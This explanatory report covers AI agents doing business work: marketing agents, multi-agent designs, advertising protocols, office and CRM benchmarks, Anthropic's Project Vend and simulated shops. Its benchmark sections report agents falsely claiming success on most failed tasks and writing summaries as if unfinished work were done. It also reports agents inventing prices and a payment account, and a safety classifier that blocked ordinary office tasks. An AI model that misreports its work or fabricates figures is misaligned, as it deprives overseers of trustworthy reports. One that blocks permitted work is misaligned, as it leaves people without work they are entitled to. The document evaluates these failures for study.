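Suppose a small company launches a hiking-map app. It gives an agent access to its search-advertising account, website, email service and its developers' list of feature requests. The goal is to gain subscribers without raising the budget or promising anything the app can't do.

The agent first requests a report on the searches that led to clicks. Searches containing "offline" or "no signal" brought 400 clicks and 24 subscriptions, a rate of 6%. All other searches brought 2,600 clicks and 52 subscriptions, or 2%. The agent then fetches the landing page, which praises the maps' beauty but doesn't mention offline use. According to the help pages, downloaded maps open without a connection, but planning a new route needs one.

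The agent now has a reason to change several things:

- It rewrites the top of the landing page to explain that hikers can download maps and use them without a signal.
- The welcome email used to invite new subscribers to share a photo. The agent replaces this with instructions for downloading a map before leaving home.
- In the advertisements, it puts offline maps into the headline and leaves out route planning.
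- It files a request for offline route planning and attaches the search figures, so that the developers can judge the demand.

The agent then fetches the page, sends a test email and checks the advertisement, which the platform has not yet approved. It reports this and stops.

A bidding tool given the same report would raise its bids on searches that contain "offline", because those clicks are worth three times as much. It can't pass the reason to the email tool, which has no variable for what subscribers want from a map. Two optimisers can exchange only the quantities their designers have provided for, such as a budget or a target cost. A language model takes text as input for every task, so the sentence "subscribers want maps that work without a signal" can affect an advertisement, an email and a request to developers, each in a different way.

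This is a difference in kind, but the boundary is less sharp in commercial products. Rijo describes a Google feature that writes advertising text from the advertiser's landing page, refreshes it at least every 48 hours and uses it only when the feature predicts better results than the advertiser's own text would get. Once someone has rewritten the landing page, this feature could add "offline" to the advertisements without an agent. But Google's engineers chose that connection in advance, and it doesn't extend to the welcome email or the developers' list. A person could also add a variable for "mentions offline use" to both the advertising and email tools, and the optimisers might then tune it better than an agent would, but the person would first have to notice that offline use was relevant to both.

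The agent's reason may also be wrong. People who search for offline maps may already be more likely to buy, in which case a new headline would change little. An agent acting on a bad explanation can repeat the mistake across four channels, while an optimiser with a bad estimate wastes money only in its own. The company could test the new headline by showing the old page to a random half of visitors and comparing subscriptions before it changes everything else.

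### Scripts, optimisers and agents

A company can also join its tools with a workflow script or move several channels into one optimiser. The three methods suit different work.

| | Workflow script | All-channel optimiser | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Handles only the cases its author wrote down | Adjusts many variables, but only those the product includes | Can combine any tools it has access to and respond to new information in text |
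| Cost | A person's time to write and maintain it; each run costs almost nothing | Setup and advertising spend; each decision is very cheap | Model charges at every step, plus a person's time for checking |
| Predictability | Same input, same steps | Individual decisions are hard to explain, but the measure is fixed | The same request can produce different steps and answers |
| Typical failure | Stops or does the wrong thing when an application or situation changes | Raises its measure in a way that doesn't help the business | Misreads a result, loses a fact or acts on a plausible but false reason |

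A script is the best choice for the sold-out product because the company knows the trigger and the right response beforehand. An agent would be too slow and expensive to bid in every auction. An agent makes more sense for work like the app launch, where nobody knew before opening the report that offline use would matter. It can also be combined with the other methods, by setting the target for a bidding tool or starting a script that makes the same approved change in several places.

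### Dividing the work among agents

A model can also act as an orchestrating agent and hand parts of a job to sub-agents, writing a brief for each. Each sub-agent works through its own loop, with its own history and tools, and returns its result as text. The sub-agents can work at the same time without filling their histories with each other's work.

However, a brief leaves things out. If the orchestrator in the launch example tells the advertising sub-agent that customers want offline use but omits the limit on route planning, the advertisement may promise too much. Agents must compress what they know into messages, and Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss a "coordination tax". A single agent, by contrast, has both the help page and the search report in its history.

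Pixis, a marketing software company, built a system of this kind called Pixie. *Pixie* (Vichare, Chaithanya and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs, all of which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. The first was a single agent with access to Pixis's statistical tools. The second had three agents working together without a planner. The third was Pixie, which has a primary agent and seven sub-agents.

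In Pixie, the primary agent divides a marketer's question among sub-agents. An analyser compares a campaign's results with the goals in its media plan. One recommender proposes changes to bids, budgets and targeting, and another looks at the longer-term structure of the campaign. Other sub-agents suggest audiences and assess the advertisements' images and text. A reconciler then looks for gaps and contradictions between the recommendations, and a reviewer checks whether the report is clear and specific enough. Either can send work back, up to a limit of three rounds of feedback. Pixie still relies on narrow optimisers for the numerical work on bids and budgets. These are statistical models, and the agents decide when to call them and explain the results.

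Expert marketers rated the answers for four campaigns on a scale from 0 to 2. Pixie scored higher than the single agent for explaining its reasoning clearly (1.75 against 1.10), correct reasoning (1.63 against 1.36) and including all relevant information (1.69 against 1.36). It scored slightly lower for conciseness and factual accuracy. The three-agent design did worse than the single agent on every criterion except conciseness, and its score for reasoning was only 0.67. These scores undercut Vichare and colleagues' conclusion that adding specialised agents improves accuracy in all cases. A planner and a good division of labour may matter more than the number of agents.

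The extra agents could add both time and cost. When asked for the best actions for a campaign, the single agent took about three minutes and cost $0.09 on average, while Pixie took nearly 17 minutes and cost $0.55. The standard deviation of Pixie's time was larger than the average, so a user could hardly predict how long an answer would take. But Pixie was faster than the single agent on two simpler questions.

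Vichare and colleagues call these results preliminary. Each design probably received only about 10 to 16 ratings per criterion, judging by the fractions in the average scores. All the authors work for Pixis, and the evaluation didn't measure sales or the time marketers saved. Pixie also covers less than the launch example. It analyses advertising on platforms such as Meta and Google and writes recommendations, but it doesn't use a customer's wish to write a welcome email or a request to developers.

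### When splitting the work helps

In a much larger comparison, Kim and colleagues tested a single agent against four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. In another, an orchestrator directed the agents. A third let the agents debate, and a hybrid combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

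All designs had the same tools, prompts and total budget of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), with an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. Equal budgets matter because extra computing alone often makes teams look better.

The results for teams with an orchestrator varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Team with orchestrator | Relative change |
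|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a command line | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

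The financial tasks are easy to divide. One agent can go through a company's official filings while another reads the news and a third examines its operations, and none has to wait for the others. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although the lookup was instant and every agent already had access to the inventory. The messages between them used up tokens that the agents needed for the task. On PlanCraft, every kind of team did between 39% and 70% worse than the single agent.

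Of the six benchmarks, WorkBench is the most like a shop's everyday administration, and splitting the work among several agents made little difference there. Teams of agents that debated did 5.6% better than a single agent. Across all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average.

Kim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than they make it sound. On WorkBench, the debating teams did better than the single agent, even though it already succeeded 63% of the time. In the regression, the interaction between the number of agents and the single agent's success is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. The term that remains significant shows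 mainly that designs do better on tasks where a single agent also does well, which doesn't show that adding agents hurts on those tasks. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, so individual scores there could be off by around 20 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' records that unchecked teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. The increase in failed tasks was much smaller, at about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

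More agents also bring more messages. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the efficient size for building applications at about eight, but bases this on the number of tokens per agent, which was lowest at that size. The total bill, which matters more to whoever pays for the system, kept growing with every agent added beyond eight.

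For the hiking app, these results favour using a single agent to work out what customers want and what the app can do, because each step depends on the last. Separate sub-agents could then write the page, the email and the advertisement at the same time, provided that each receives both the reason and the limit on route planning. With only three short texts to write, splitting the work may not be worth the trouble.

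### Common interfaces

Without a common standard, connecting ten agents to ten applications would take up to 100 connections. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard from 2024 that gives applications a common way to offer tools and data to agents. Each application needs one MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and carries out calls to them. Each agent needs one MCP client, so 20 pieces of software can replace the 100 connections.

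A revision of the Model Context Protocol published on 28 July 2026 removed sessions, so each call must now carry its own context (PPC Land, 2026). If several calls belong together, the server can issue an identifier, called a handle, which the agent includes in later calls (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). For example, an agent that opens a draft campaign might receive the handle "draft-817" and need it to add a headline. The change makes servers easier to run, but an agent can lose track of the draft if its harness has cut the handle from its history.

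MCP gives agents a way to call tools but doesn't define what an advertising order or an audience is. Two newer standards are meant to do that. One, the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), dates from October 2025 and defines tools that agents can call on publishers' advertising servers. PPC Land lists nine core tasks in AdCP, including finding advertising space from a description in ordinary language, buying it and reporting on delivery.

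IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for digital advertising, has a competing set, the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). Its Buyer Agent takes a campaign brief, divides the budget between channels, researches sellers, negotiates prices, asks a person for approval and books the deals. Monks, a marketing agency, describes its structure as a hierarchy in which a portfolio manager sets the strategy, channel specialists apply it to areas such as video or mobile, and other agents do limited tasks such as pricing.

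Shailley Singh, IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer, argues that AdCP and AAMP overlap, rejecting some commentators' view that AdCP is the standard for planning campaigns and AAMP the one for delivering individual advertisements. PPC Land reports that he lists 13 functions that both cover, from finding sellers to human approval, and points out that MCP "does not reconcile their advertising semantics". Singh has an interest in the dispute, but the overlap means a company may have to describe the same advertising space twice. Adoption was also small in March 2026, when IAB Tech Lab's registry of agents had ten entries, all MCP servers.

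The step between a buyer's brief and a firm order is still mostly manual. In September, IAB Tech Lab (2026) proposed a common format for it, called OpenProposal, as part of AAMP 3.0. Rijo (2026), in *IAB Tech Lab gives industry until October 22 to weigh in*, counts 71 fields in the draft, three of which require negotiation.

Data in a standard format can still be false, and this has already caused problems with prices. Advertisers often pay by CPM, the cost per thousand impressions. When price data were missing from a negotiation, earlier versions of the AAMP agents could invent a CPM that looked just like a real one. PPC Land reports that version 2.3, released on 30 July 2026, added a field that records the source of each price throughout the negotiation. A company can use this field to trace prices and block any without a source, so that the agent has to report a missing price instead of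 inventing one.

According to IAB Tech Lab (2026), the same release makes any route that commits spending follow deterministic rules and requires human approval for deals outside set value limits. In effect, this puts a workflow script inside the agent at the point where a mistake costs most. Neither IAB Tech Lab nor PPC Land reports how often agents invented prices before or after the change. The field also can't show whether a price is good, so an agent can record the source of a quotation correctly and still pay far too much.

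## How reliably do agents complete work that spans several applications?

A tester can judge an agent's work by its final message or by what has changed in the applications, and the two methods often give different results. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes a phone benchmark called AndroidWorld, in which a text message counts as sent only if it appears in the phone's message database.

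In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) apply the same rule to office work. Both work for Zapier, which makes Zapier Agents. The benchmark simulates 47 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with about 500 endpoints (the addresses where a program sends commands). The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources.

Each task sets up a small fictional company and gives the agent one instruction, and the agent can't ask questions. It has two tools. One searches endpoint descriptions by keyword and returns the five closest matches, and the other sends a command to an endpoint. After at most 50 steps, a program compares the final state of the applications with a list of conditions. The agent passes only if every condition holds. The steps it took and its final message don't affect the score.

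### One sale, six conditions

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* sets out one task in detail. A user writes that the company has just closed the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal". The agent has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team under the company's routing policy. Along the way it must confirm the customer's tier (its size class), convert currencies if necessary and look for open support cases. Several things can go wrong:

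- The sales database contains three similar deals, for Meridian Corp (€120,000), Meridian Solutions ($150,000) and Meridian Corporation ($95,000).
- A spreadsheet has two exchange rates for the euro, $1.10 from 10 January and $1.30 from 25 January. The newer rate makes the deal worth $156,000, while the older one gives $132,000.
- The customer's tier is "Mid-Market" in a row from December and "Enterprise" in a row from January.
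- The instruction mentions a routing policy but not where it is. The agent has to find it in an email, which sends Enterprise deals to the executive team and Mid-Market deals to the vice-president of sales. The support-escalation team must also hear about any deal whose account has a serious open support case.
- Such a case exists, but on the account of Meridian Corp's parent company.

The program then tests six conditions. The right deal must have the status "Closed Won". The executive team and the support-escalation team must each have an email that mentions the deal, $156,000 and the Enterprise tier. The last three conditions, which an agent that did nothing would also satisfy, are that no notice of the win went to the vice-president of sales, the small-business team or the general sales team.

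If an agent meets each of six conditions 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it meets all six only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

But the errors in this task aren't independent. An agent that relies on the old tier also writes to the vice-president instead of the executive team, so it breaks two conditions at once. The agent would pass 90% of the time if the errors always fell on the same runs, but only 40% of the time if each condition failed in a different tenth of the runs.

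Most of the tasks have more than six conditions. The private set that Zapier keeps for scoring has 657 tasks with nearly 12,000 conditions, or about 18 each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). If errors were independent and an agent met each condition 90% of the time, it would pass an 18-condition task 15% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would have to meet each condition 99.4% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the difficulty, because many of the conditions are prohibitions that hold until the agent breaks them. If the first agent checked its work and corrected half of its errors, its success rate would rise from 90% to 95% on each condition and from 15% to 40% on the whole task.

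### Where the difficulty lies

When Shepard and Salimans released the benchmark in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most private tasks, at 9.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 9.6% and GPT 5.4 at 7.6%. Opus cost $1.80 per task and Gemini $0.54.

Shepard and Salimans tested Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, with different amounts of help, so those runs are more informative than the ranking.

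| What Haiku had to work with | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, with a search tool for finding endpoints | 1.5% |
| Ordinary tasks, with Zapier's simplified tools | 2.0% |
| Ordinary tasks, with only the tools each task needs | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks, with hints | about 80–100% |
| Simple tasks with explicit instructions | 97% |

The hints named the endpoints to call and gave clues about what to enter, but left out the values. With this help Haiku could do most of the tasks, so it was able to make the calls. Giving Haiku only the commands it needed, instead of all 500, barely raised its score, so finding the right commands wasn't the main obstacle either. The same change raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 9.6% to 14.3%. Most of the difficulty must therefore lie in working out which records and rules matter and then applying them. Because the hints combine several kinds of help,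 the results can't separate the difficulty of finding a rule from that of following it.

Task length alone doesn't explain the low scores. According to EvalScope's *automation bench*, the simple set contains 200 tasks with one or two steps each. If an ordinary task consisted of ten such pieces, and Haiku did each correctly 97% of the time with independent errors, it would finish about 74% of ordinary tasks rather than the 1.5% it actually finished.

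The failures that Shepard and Salimans describe fit this explanation. Agents often gave up after a few general searches, or assumed that some information was in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. Given a dozen emails to process, they often handled only some and then wrote a summary as if they had finished. They also paraphrased text they were told to copy exactly.

Some of the failures may be less serious than they sound, because the grading program checks for exact text. In another published task, the agent has to create a task from an email about a fire drill and notify a Slack channel. The program checks the channel for "Due: 2026-02-18", so a message that gave the date as "18 February" would fail. The published version is simplified, and the full version may require that format.

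The tasks are also deliberately harder than typical office work. Shepard and Salimans started from the kinds of workflow that customers had sent in with complaints about Zapier's own agents. They used AI models to turn these into fictional tasks, then added irrelevant records, similar names and overriding rules to any that proved too easy. The 9.9% is therefore a poor guide to how much of a company's routine work an agent could have done in April. They also give no score for people, and a new employee might well use the old exchange rate by mistake too.

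### When the agent reports success and is wrong

The agents usually reported success even when they had failed. Opus did so in 72% of its failures, GPT 5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Out of every 100 tasks, Opus completed about 10 and wrongly reported success on about 65. Even if it reported every real success, only about one in eight of its success reports was true. On the same assumption, the figure was about one in ten for Gemini and about one in eleven for GPT 5.4.

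An agent can make these reports without intending to deceive. If it marks the wrong Meridian deal as won, the application accepts the command and the history shows only successful calls. Fetching the record afterwards doesn't reveal the mistake, because the record has the status the agent gave it. To catch the mistake, the agent has to check its choice of deal against the instruction and the policy.

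A person who checks the work has a similar problem. A sales manager who knows the routing policy can quickly tell whether the email went to the right team, but someone who doesn't know it has to repeat much of the agent's search. Mostly Serious' *What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (2026), a briefing from a consultancy that sells AI pilot projects, recommends that a person approve every action that can't be undone. This is sensible, but the approval is only useful if the person knows the rules.

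In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) measured how much an evaluator would miss by reading only the agent's replies. They work for Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management (CRM) software. In their 555 tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer while changing records in areas such as retail, travel and payments. Each task can require specific actions, a set order, a final state and a suitable reply, and can forbid other actions. The agent must meet all of a task's requirements.

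In one case, an agent handled a customer's $15.50 purchase. Its reply was fine and it called the right tools in the right order, but it ran the checkout twice, so the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Only the check on the final state caught the error. In the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues analysed this way, grading the replies alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

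This gap is far smaller than in AutomationBench, mainly because the agents failed much less often. The 16 systems completed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in first place. Running it on the whole set cost about $16, compared with $191 for Claude Opus 5, which came second. Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average of 56%. Unlike AutomationBench, this benchmark also grades how agents carry out the task, so an agent that reached the right result with an unexpected tool could fail.

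Agents were better at avoiding forbidden actions than at completing tasks. On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, they respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of attempts but met every requirement in only 66.8%. Nearly three quarters of the failures on these tasks involved no violation. A low number of violations is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable. In Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, an independent run of Zapier's private tasks, Gemma 3 12B, a small model from an older generation, was among the models with the fewest violations. Its average rounds to zero, probably because it did too little to violate any prohibitions.

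Banerjee and colleagues also ran all the tasks three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% and completed 78.2% of the tasks on every attempt. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk of failure, it would have completed only about 63% of the tasks all three times, so most of its failures must recur on the same tasks. This is mostly good news for a business, because an agent that has handled a certain kind of request several times will probably handle it again. But a task that has failed will often fail again when rerun.

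### How far scores had risen by December

AutomationBench's scores had changed beyond recognition by 4 December 2026, when Zapier's leaderboard listed these results:

| Business function | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.0% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 68.0% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65.0% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59.0% |
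| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46.0% |
| HR | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.3% |

On 21 April, according to Mostly Serious, the best scores had been 18.0% in marketing, 10.0% in support and 8.3% in finance.

The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. The December leaderboard used version 1.0.6 of the benchmark, and Shepard and Salimans had planned to correct errors and unrealistic tasks as they found them, so some of the rise could come from changes to the tasks or the grading. Artificial Analysis also found a large rise, using a more lenient measure, the share of objectives that an agent completes without breaking a business rule. Its best score was 48.6% in July and later reached 79.3%, with Gemini 4 Neon. But Artificial Analysis uses Zapier's tasks and conditions, so any change to them could affect its scores too.

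Models may also have improved by practising on the 600 public tasks, which Zapier offers as a training environment with the same simulated applications as the private set. A developer could do this without obtaining any private tasks, but neither Zapier nor Artificial Analysis reports that any developer did. If one did, part of the gain would reflect preparation for these 47 applications, and a company with different software would benefit less from it.

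Even so, such effects alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 8% to 65% in finance. In July, Artificial Analysis found that finance was the hardest function, with agents completing only about a third of its objectives, roughly half the rate for support and operations. By December the best finance score was well ahead of the best support score. A company that rejected agents for its bookkeeping in the spring would have had good reason to retest them in the autumn.

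Agents still completed whole tasks much less often than individual objectives. Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the individual objectives in Artificial Analysis' runs, but no more than 68% of the tasks in any function on Zapier's leaderboard, where missing a single condition fails the task. The leaderboard still lists false-success rates only for the April models, so it doesn't show whether the newer models detect their own failures more reliably.

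A developer's safeguards can interrupt the work too. Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5.1 with a safety classifier that blocks steps it rates as risky. On Zapier's private set, a second model had to step in on 260 of the 657 tasks, although these were ordinary office jobs.

Zapier has a commercial interest in the benchmark's results. Clifton (2026) explains in *Introducing AutomationBench* that the company first built the benchmark to decide which models to use in its own products. It can use high scores to sell agents and low scores to sell the simplified tools that it found improved them. But the public tasks let outsiders inspect the method, and Artificial Analysis' runs provide some independent confirmation.

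### Questions about real advertising accounts

Agents also make mistakes in work that requires no changes to any application. For *AD-Bench*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 questions from users of Tencent's advertising platform. Human experts answered each one with the platform's tools while the researchers recorded every tool call. After cleaning and selection, 225 questions remained. The researchers don't store the answers, because the figures in a live account change every day. Instead, they repeat the experts' calls at the time of the test and compare the current answer with the agent's.

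| Type of question | Number | Example | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one figure | 31 | Yesterday's total cost across all accounts | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Filter or compare figures | 111 | Week-on-week growth in cost | 82.9% | 77.5% |
| Combine several conditions and make a judgement | 83 | Whether click rates for video and image advertisements both exceed the threshold for excellence | 61.4% | 63.9% |
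| All questions | 225 | | 76.9% | 75.1% |

Opus had the highest score overall, but Gemini answered two more of the hardest questions correctly. A difference of two questions is too small to show which model is better, especially as Gemini 3.1 Pro also marked the answers.

Opus failed on 52 questions, and Hu and colleagues identified 55 errors in those attempts:

- In 15 cases it chose the wrong tool, called tools in the wrong order or stopped too early.
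- In another 15 it ignored part of the question, such as the period or the ranking that the user had asked for.
- It made 10 mistakes in calculating or processing the data.
- In 8 cases it gave a tool the wrong details, such as a wrong date range, account filter or attribution window.
- It lost track of earlier results in 4 cases and relied on an unsupported assumption in 3.

A wrong attribution window is especially hard to notice. If a user wants the sales credited within seven days of a click and the agent requests those credited within one day, the platform returns a real figure, but for the wrong window. Someone who then moves part of the budget based on that figure adds this error to the weaknesses that credited sales already have.

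Allowing several attempts helps some models more than others. DeepSeek-V4 answered 55.4% of the hardest questions correctly with one attempt and 73.5% correctly at least once in three attempts. Opus improved only from 61.4% to 65.1%. The extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which answer is correct, and the person asking usually can't.

Hu and colleagues used AD-Bench to improve an agent that Tencent had in service. Over three versions, the agent's accuracy on the benchmark rose from 57.6% to 70.2%, and the share of favourable user ratings rose from 65.6% to 88.4%. The ratings may be higher than the accuracy because real users ask more easy questions than the benchmark contains. Some users may also have judged the agent by its reply and approved of answers that were wrong.

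### Beyond the simulated office

The best scores also depend heavily on how researchers choose and grade the tasks. *StartupBench* takes its tasks from AI products that already have paying or regular users and asks for complete deliverables, which it grades against detailed criteria. The strongest model completed only about 30% of the tasks, although many attempts made substantial progress. The main causes of failure included trouble following complex instructions and a lack of specialist knowledge. A business can't use this 30%, or the 84% from CRM-Agent-Bench, as an estimate for its own work unless its tasks resemble those in the corresponding benchmark.

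AutomationBench leaves out some of the difficulties of working in a real company. The agent never has to log in, and no colleague edits a spreadsheet while the agent is reading it. Every task begins with fresh records, so a wrong price entered on Monday doesn't end up in Tuesday's newsletter or Friday's accounts. Only trials in which an agent runs a business for weeks or months can show whether such errors build up. Xu and colleagues distinguish between work that ends when the agent delivers it and responsibilities that stay open as new events arrive. The Meridian task ends with two emails, but a real account manager would still have to deal with the replies.

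In other ways the simulation is harder than real work. An employee who found three deals with nearly the same name could ask a colleague which one had just closed. AutomationBench doesn't allow such questions, so an agent has to guess or keep searching. CRM-Agent-Bench includes a conversation, but with a simulated customer, who may be more or less helpful than a real one.

None of these benchmarks measures whether the work was worth doing. AutomationBench can confirm that a newsletter went to the right list, but its fictional customers never decide whether to buy anything. An agent could therefore score 100% on the marketing tasks while spending the advertising budget on people who would have bought anyway.

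The same limitation applies to search ranking. A benchmark can check whether an agent has changed a page's title as instructed, but none of the four benchmarks measures whether such a change moves the page up in the search results. A sound test would need a real search engine and enough similar pages to form two groups. The testers would let the agent edit a random half of the pages, then wait several weeks before comparing them with the unedited half.

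## What happens when an agent is given a whole business to run?

Running a business for weeks is difficult in ways that a single task isn't. A decision that helps one part of the business can hurt another, as when a 20% discount in a newsletter sells the stock but leaves too little cash to reorder. Results also arrive late. An agent that buys 40 jackets in March may not learn until April that customers have returned half of them, and by then the purchase may no longer be in its history. Customers and suppliers make requests, and many ask again after a refusal. The work also has no set end, so the agent has to judge when to drop a product and when to keep going through a bad month.

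### A shop in the office lunchroom

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop with real customers in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could also search the web, keep notes and send simulated emails to wholesalers. Andon Labs, the AI testing company that helped build the shop, played the wholesalers, and its staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

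The shop lost money, most steeply on metal cubes. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others then requested them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could take one for free.

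Some of Claudius's errors became visible only over time. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, and one of them pointed out that about 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. If the test had ended with the announcement, this would have counted as a success.

On 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after writing notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Anthropic could not explain what caused the episode or why Claudius recovered.

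Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) report on the second phase, from December, describes a much better business, with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, although the shop still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items. Anthropic had changed many things along the way:

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5) | No separate measurement |
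| A display of what each item had cost, a customer database, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering | Helpful, but Anthropic gives no figure |
| A required check of price and delivery time before each quote | Higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery times |
| A second agent as manager | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits |
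| A separate agent for clothing and other branded goods | A decent profit on many of the products |

Anthropic considers the required check one of the most effective changes, but doubts that the manager agent helped at all. The manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it ran on the same model as Claudius, so it had many of the same blind spots. The customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have improved the accounts even if Claudius had stayed the same.

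Besides stacking shelves, people had to be involved in every purchase, because Claudius had no means of paying. Staff also stepped in when the two agents were about to agree a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids, and when Claudius offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours this took. The arrangement was similar at the seven vending machines Andon Labs had installed in offices by August 2025. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents made all the business decisions, and staff helped with ordering and physical work on request.

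### Was it the model or the tools?

To separate the effects of the model and the tools, Anthropic would have had to give the old model the new tools and the new model the old ones. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison in a simulation. Each agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days, starting with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000. It can list up to 50 of 98,843 real products. It holds no stock, because it buys each item from a supplier only after a customer has ordered it, but it pays the supplier immediately and receives the customer's money days later.

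Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses, ReAct and Hermes, running each pairing three times. ReAct offered only the simulation's 26 tools, while Hermes added code execution, planning aids, extra memory and written procedures that the agent could revise. On average, agents finished with 53% more in Hermes. The gains ranged from 188% for Qwen3.7-Max to 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, but Kimi K2.6 did 4% worse. The choice of model made a larger difference. In ReAct, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with six times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

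One use of the extra tools was quite ordinary. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a short program to price its first 50 products, using the formula

p = max(1.70c, c + 6),

where c is the cost, and then rounding up to a price that ends in .9. An item that costs 5 yuan sells for 11.9, and one that costs 20 sells for 34.9. This guarantees a minimum margin on every item, which Claudius lacked when it quoted prices for metal cubes.

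### Three beginners and a fixed rule

MerchantBench also has two baselines that most such tests lack. In one, three people with no e-commerce experience each ran the shop for the full simulated year, over five real days. In the other, a simple program ran the shop for the year by a fixed rule. Every day it removed products that had sold nothing for a week or had supply problems, and filled the gaps using keywords from the market report.

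| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three beginners | 217.6 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes | 59.5 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes | 52.9 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct | 40.9 | 996 | 51.3% | 7,257 |
| Fixed rule | 24.5 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 3,236 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in ReAct | 6.6 | 450 | 41.9% | 660 |

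The best agent reached 27% of the beginners' average, and six of the 16 combinations of model and harness did worse than the rule. The beginners accepted a lower margin and sold far more. As their cash grew, they moved into more expensive products, and they changed their range with the seasons.

Many agents did less as the year went on. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, then took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, and went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Qwen3.7-Max mistook day 285 for the end of the year and, with 83 days left, stopped filling empty places. But constant activity wasn't enough. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct made almost as many tool calls as the beginners but finished with less than a fifth of their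 assets.

Three people are a small sample, and they worked from a dashboard rather than through tool calls. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap. Still, agents that lose to a rule only a few lines long do not yet run a shop well, at least in this simulation.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger simulation that gives the agent ¥100,000 and up to four online stores to run for a year. The agent has to buy stock in advance and bargain with suppliers, about a quarter of whom cheat. Money from a sale stays in escrow for nine days after the goods ship, then moves to a platform wallet, and the agent must withdraw it before spending it. In one example, an order that costs ¥2,447 brings in its first cash on day 16. An agent goes bankrupt if its bank balance stays below zero for ten days in a row.

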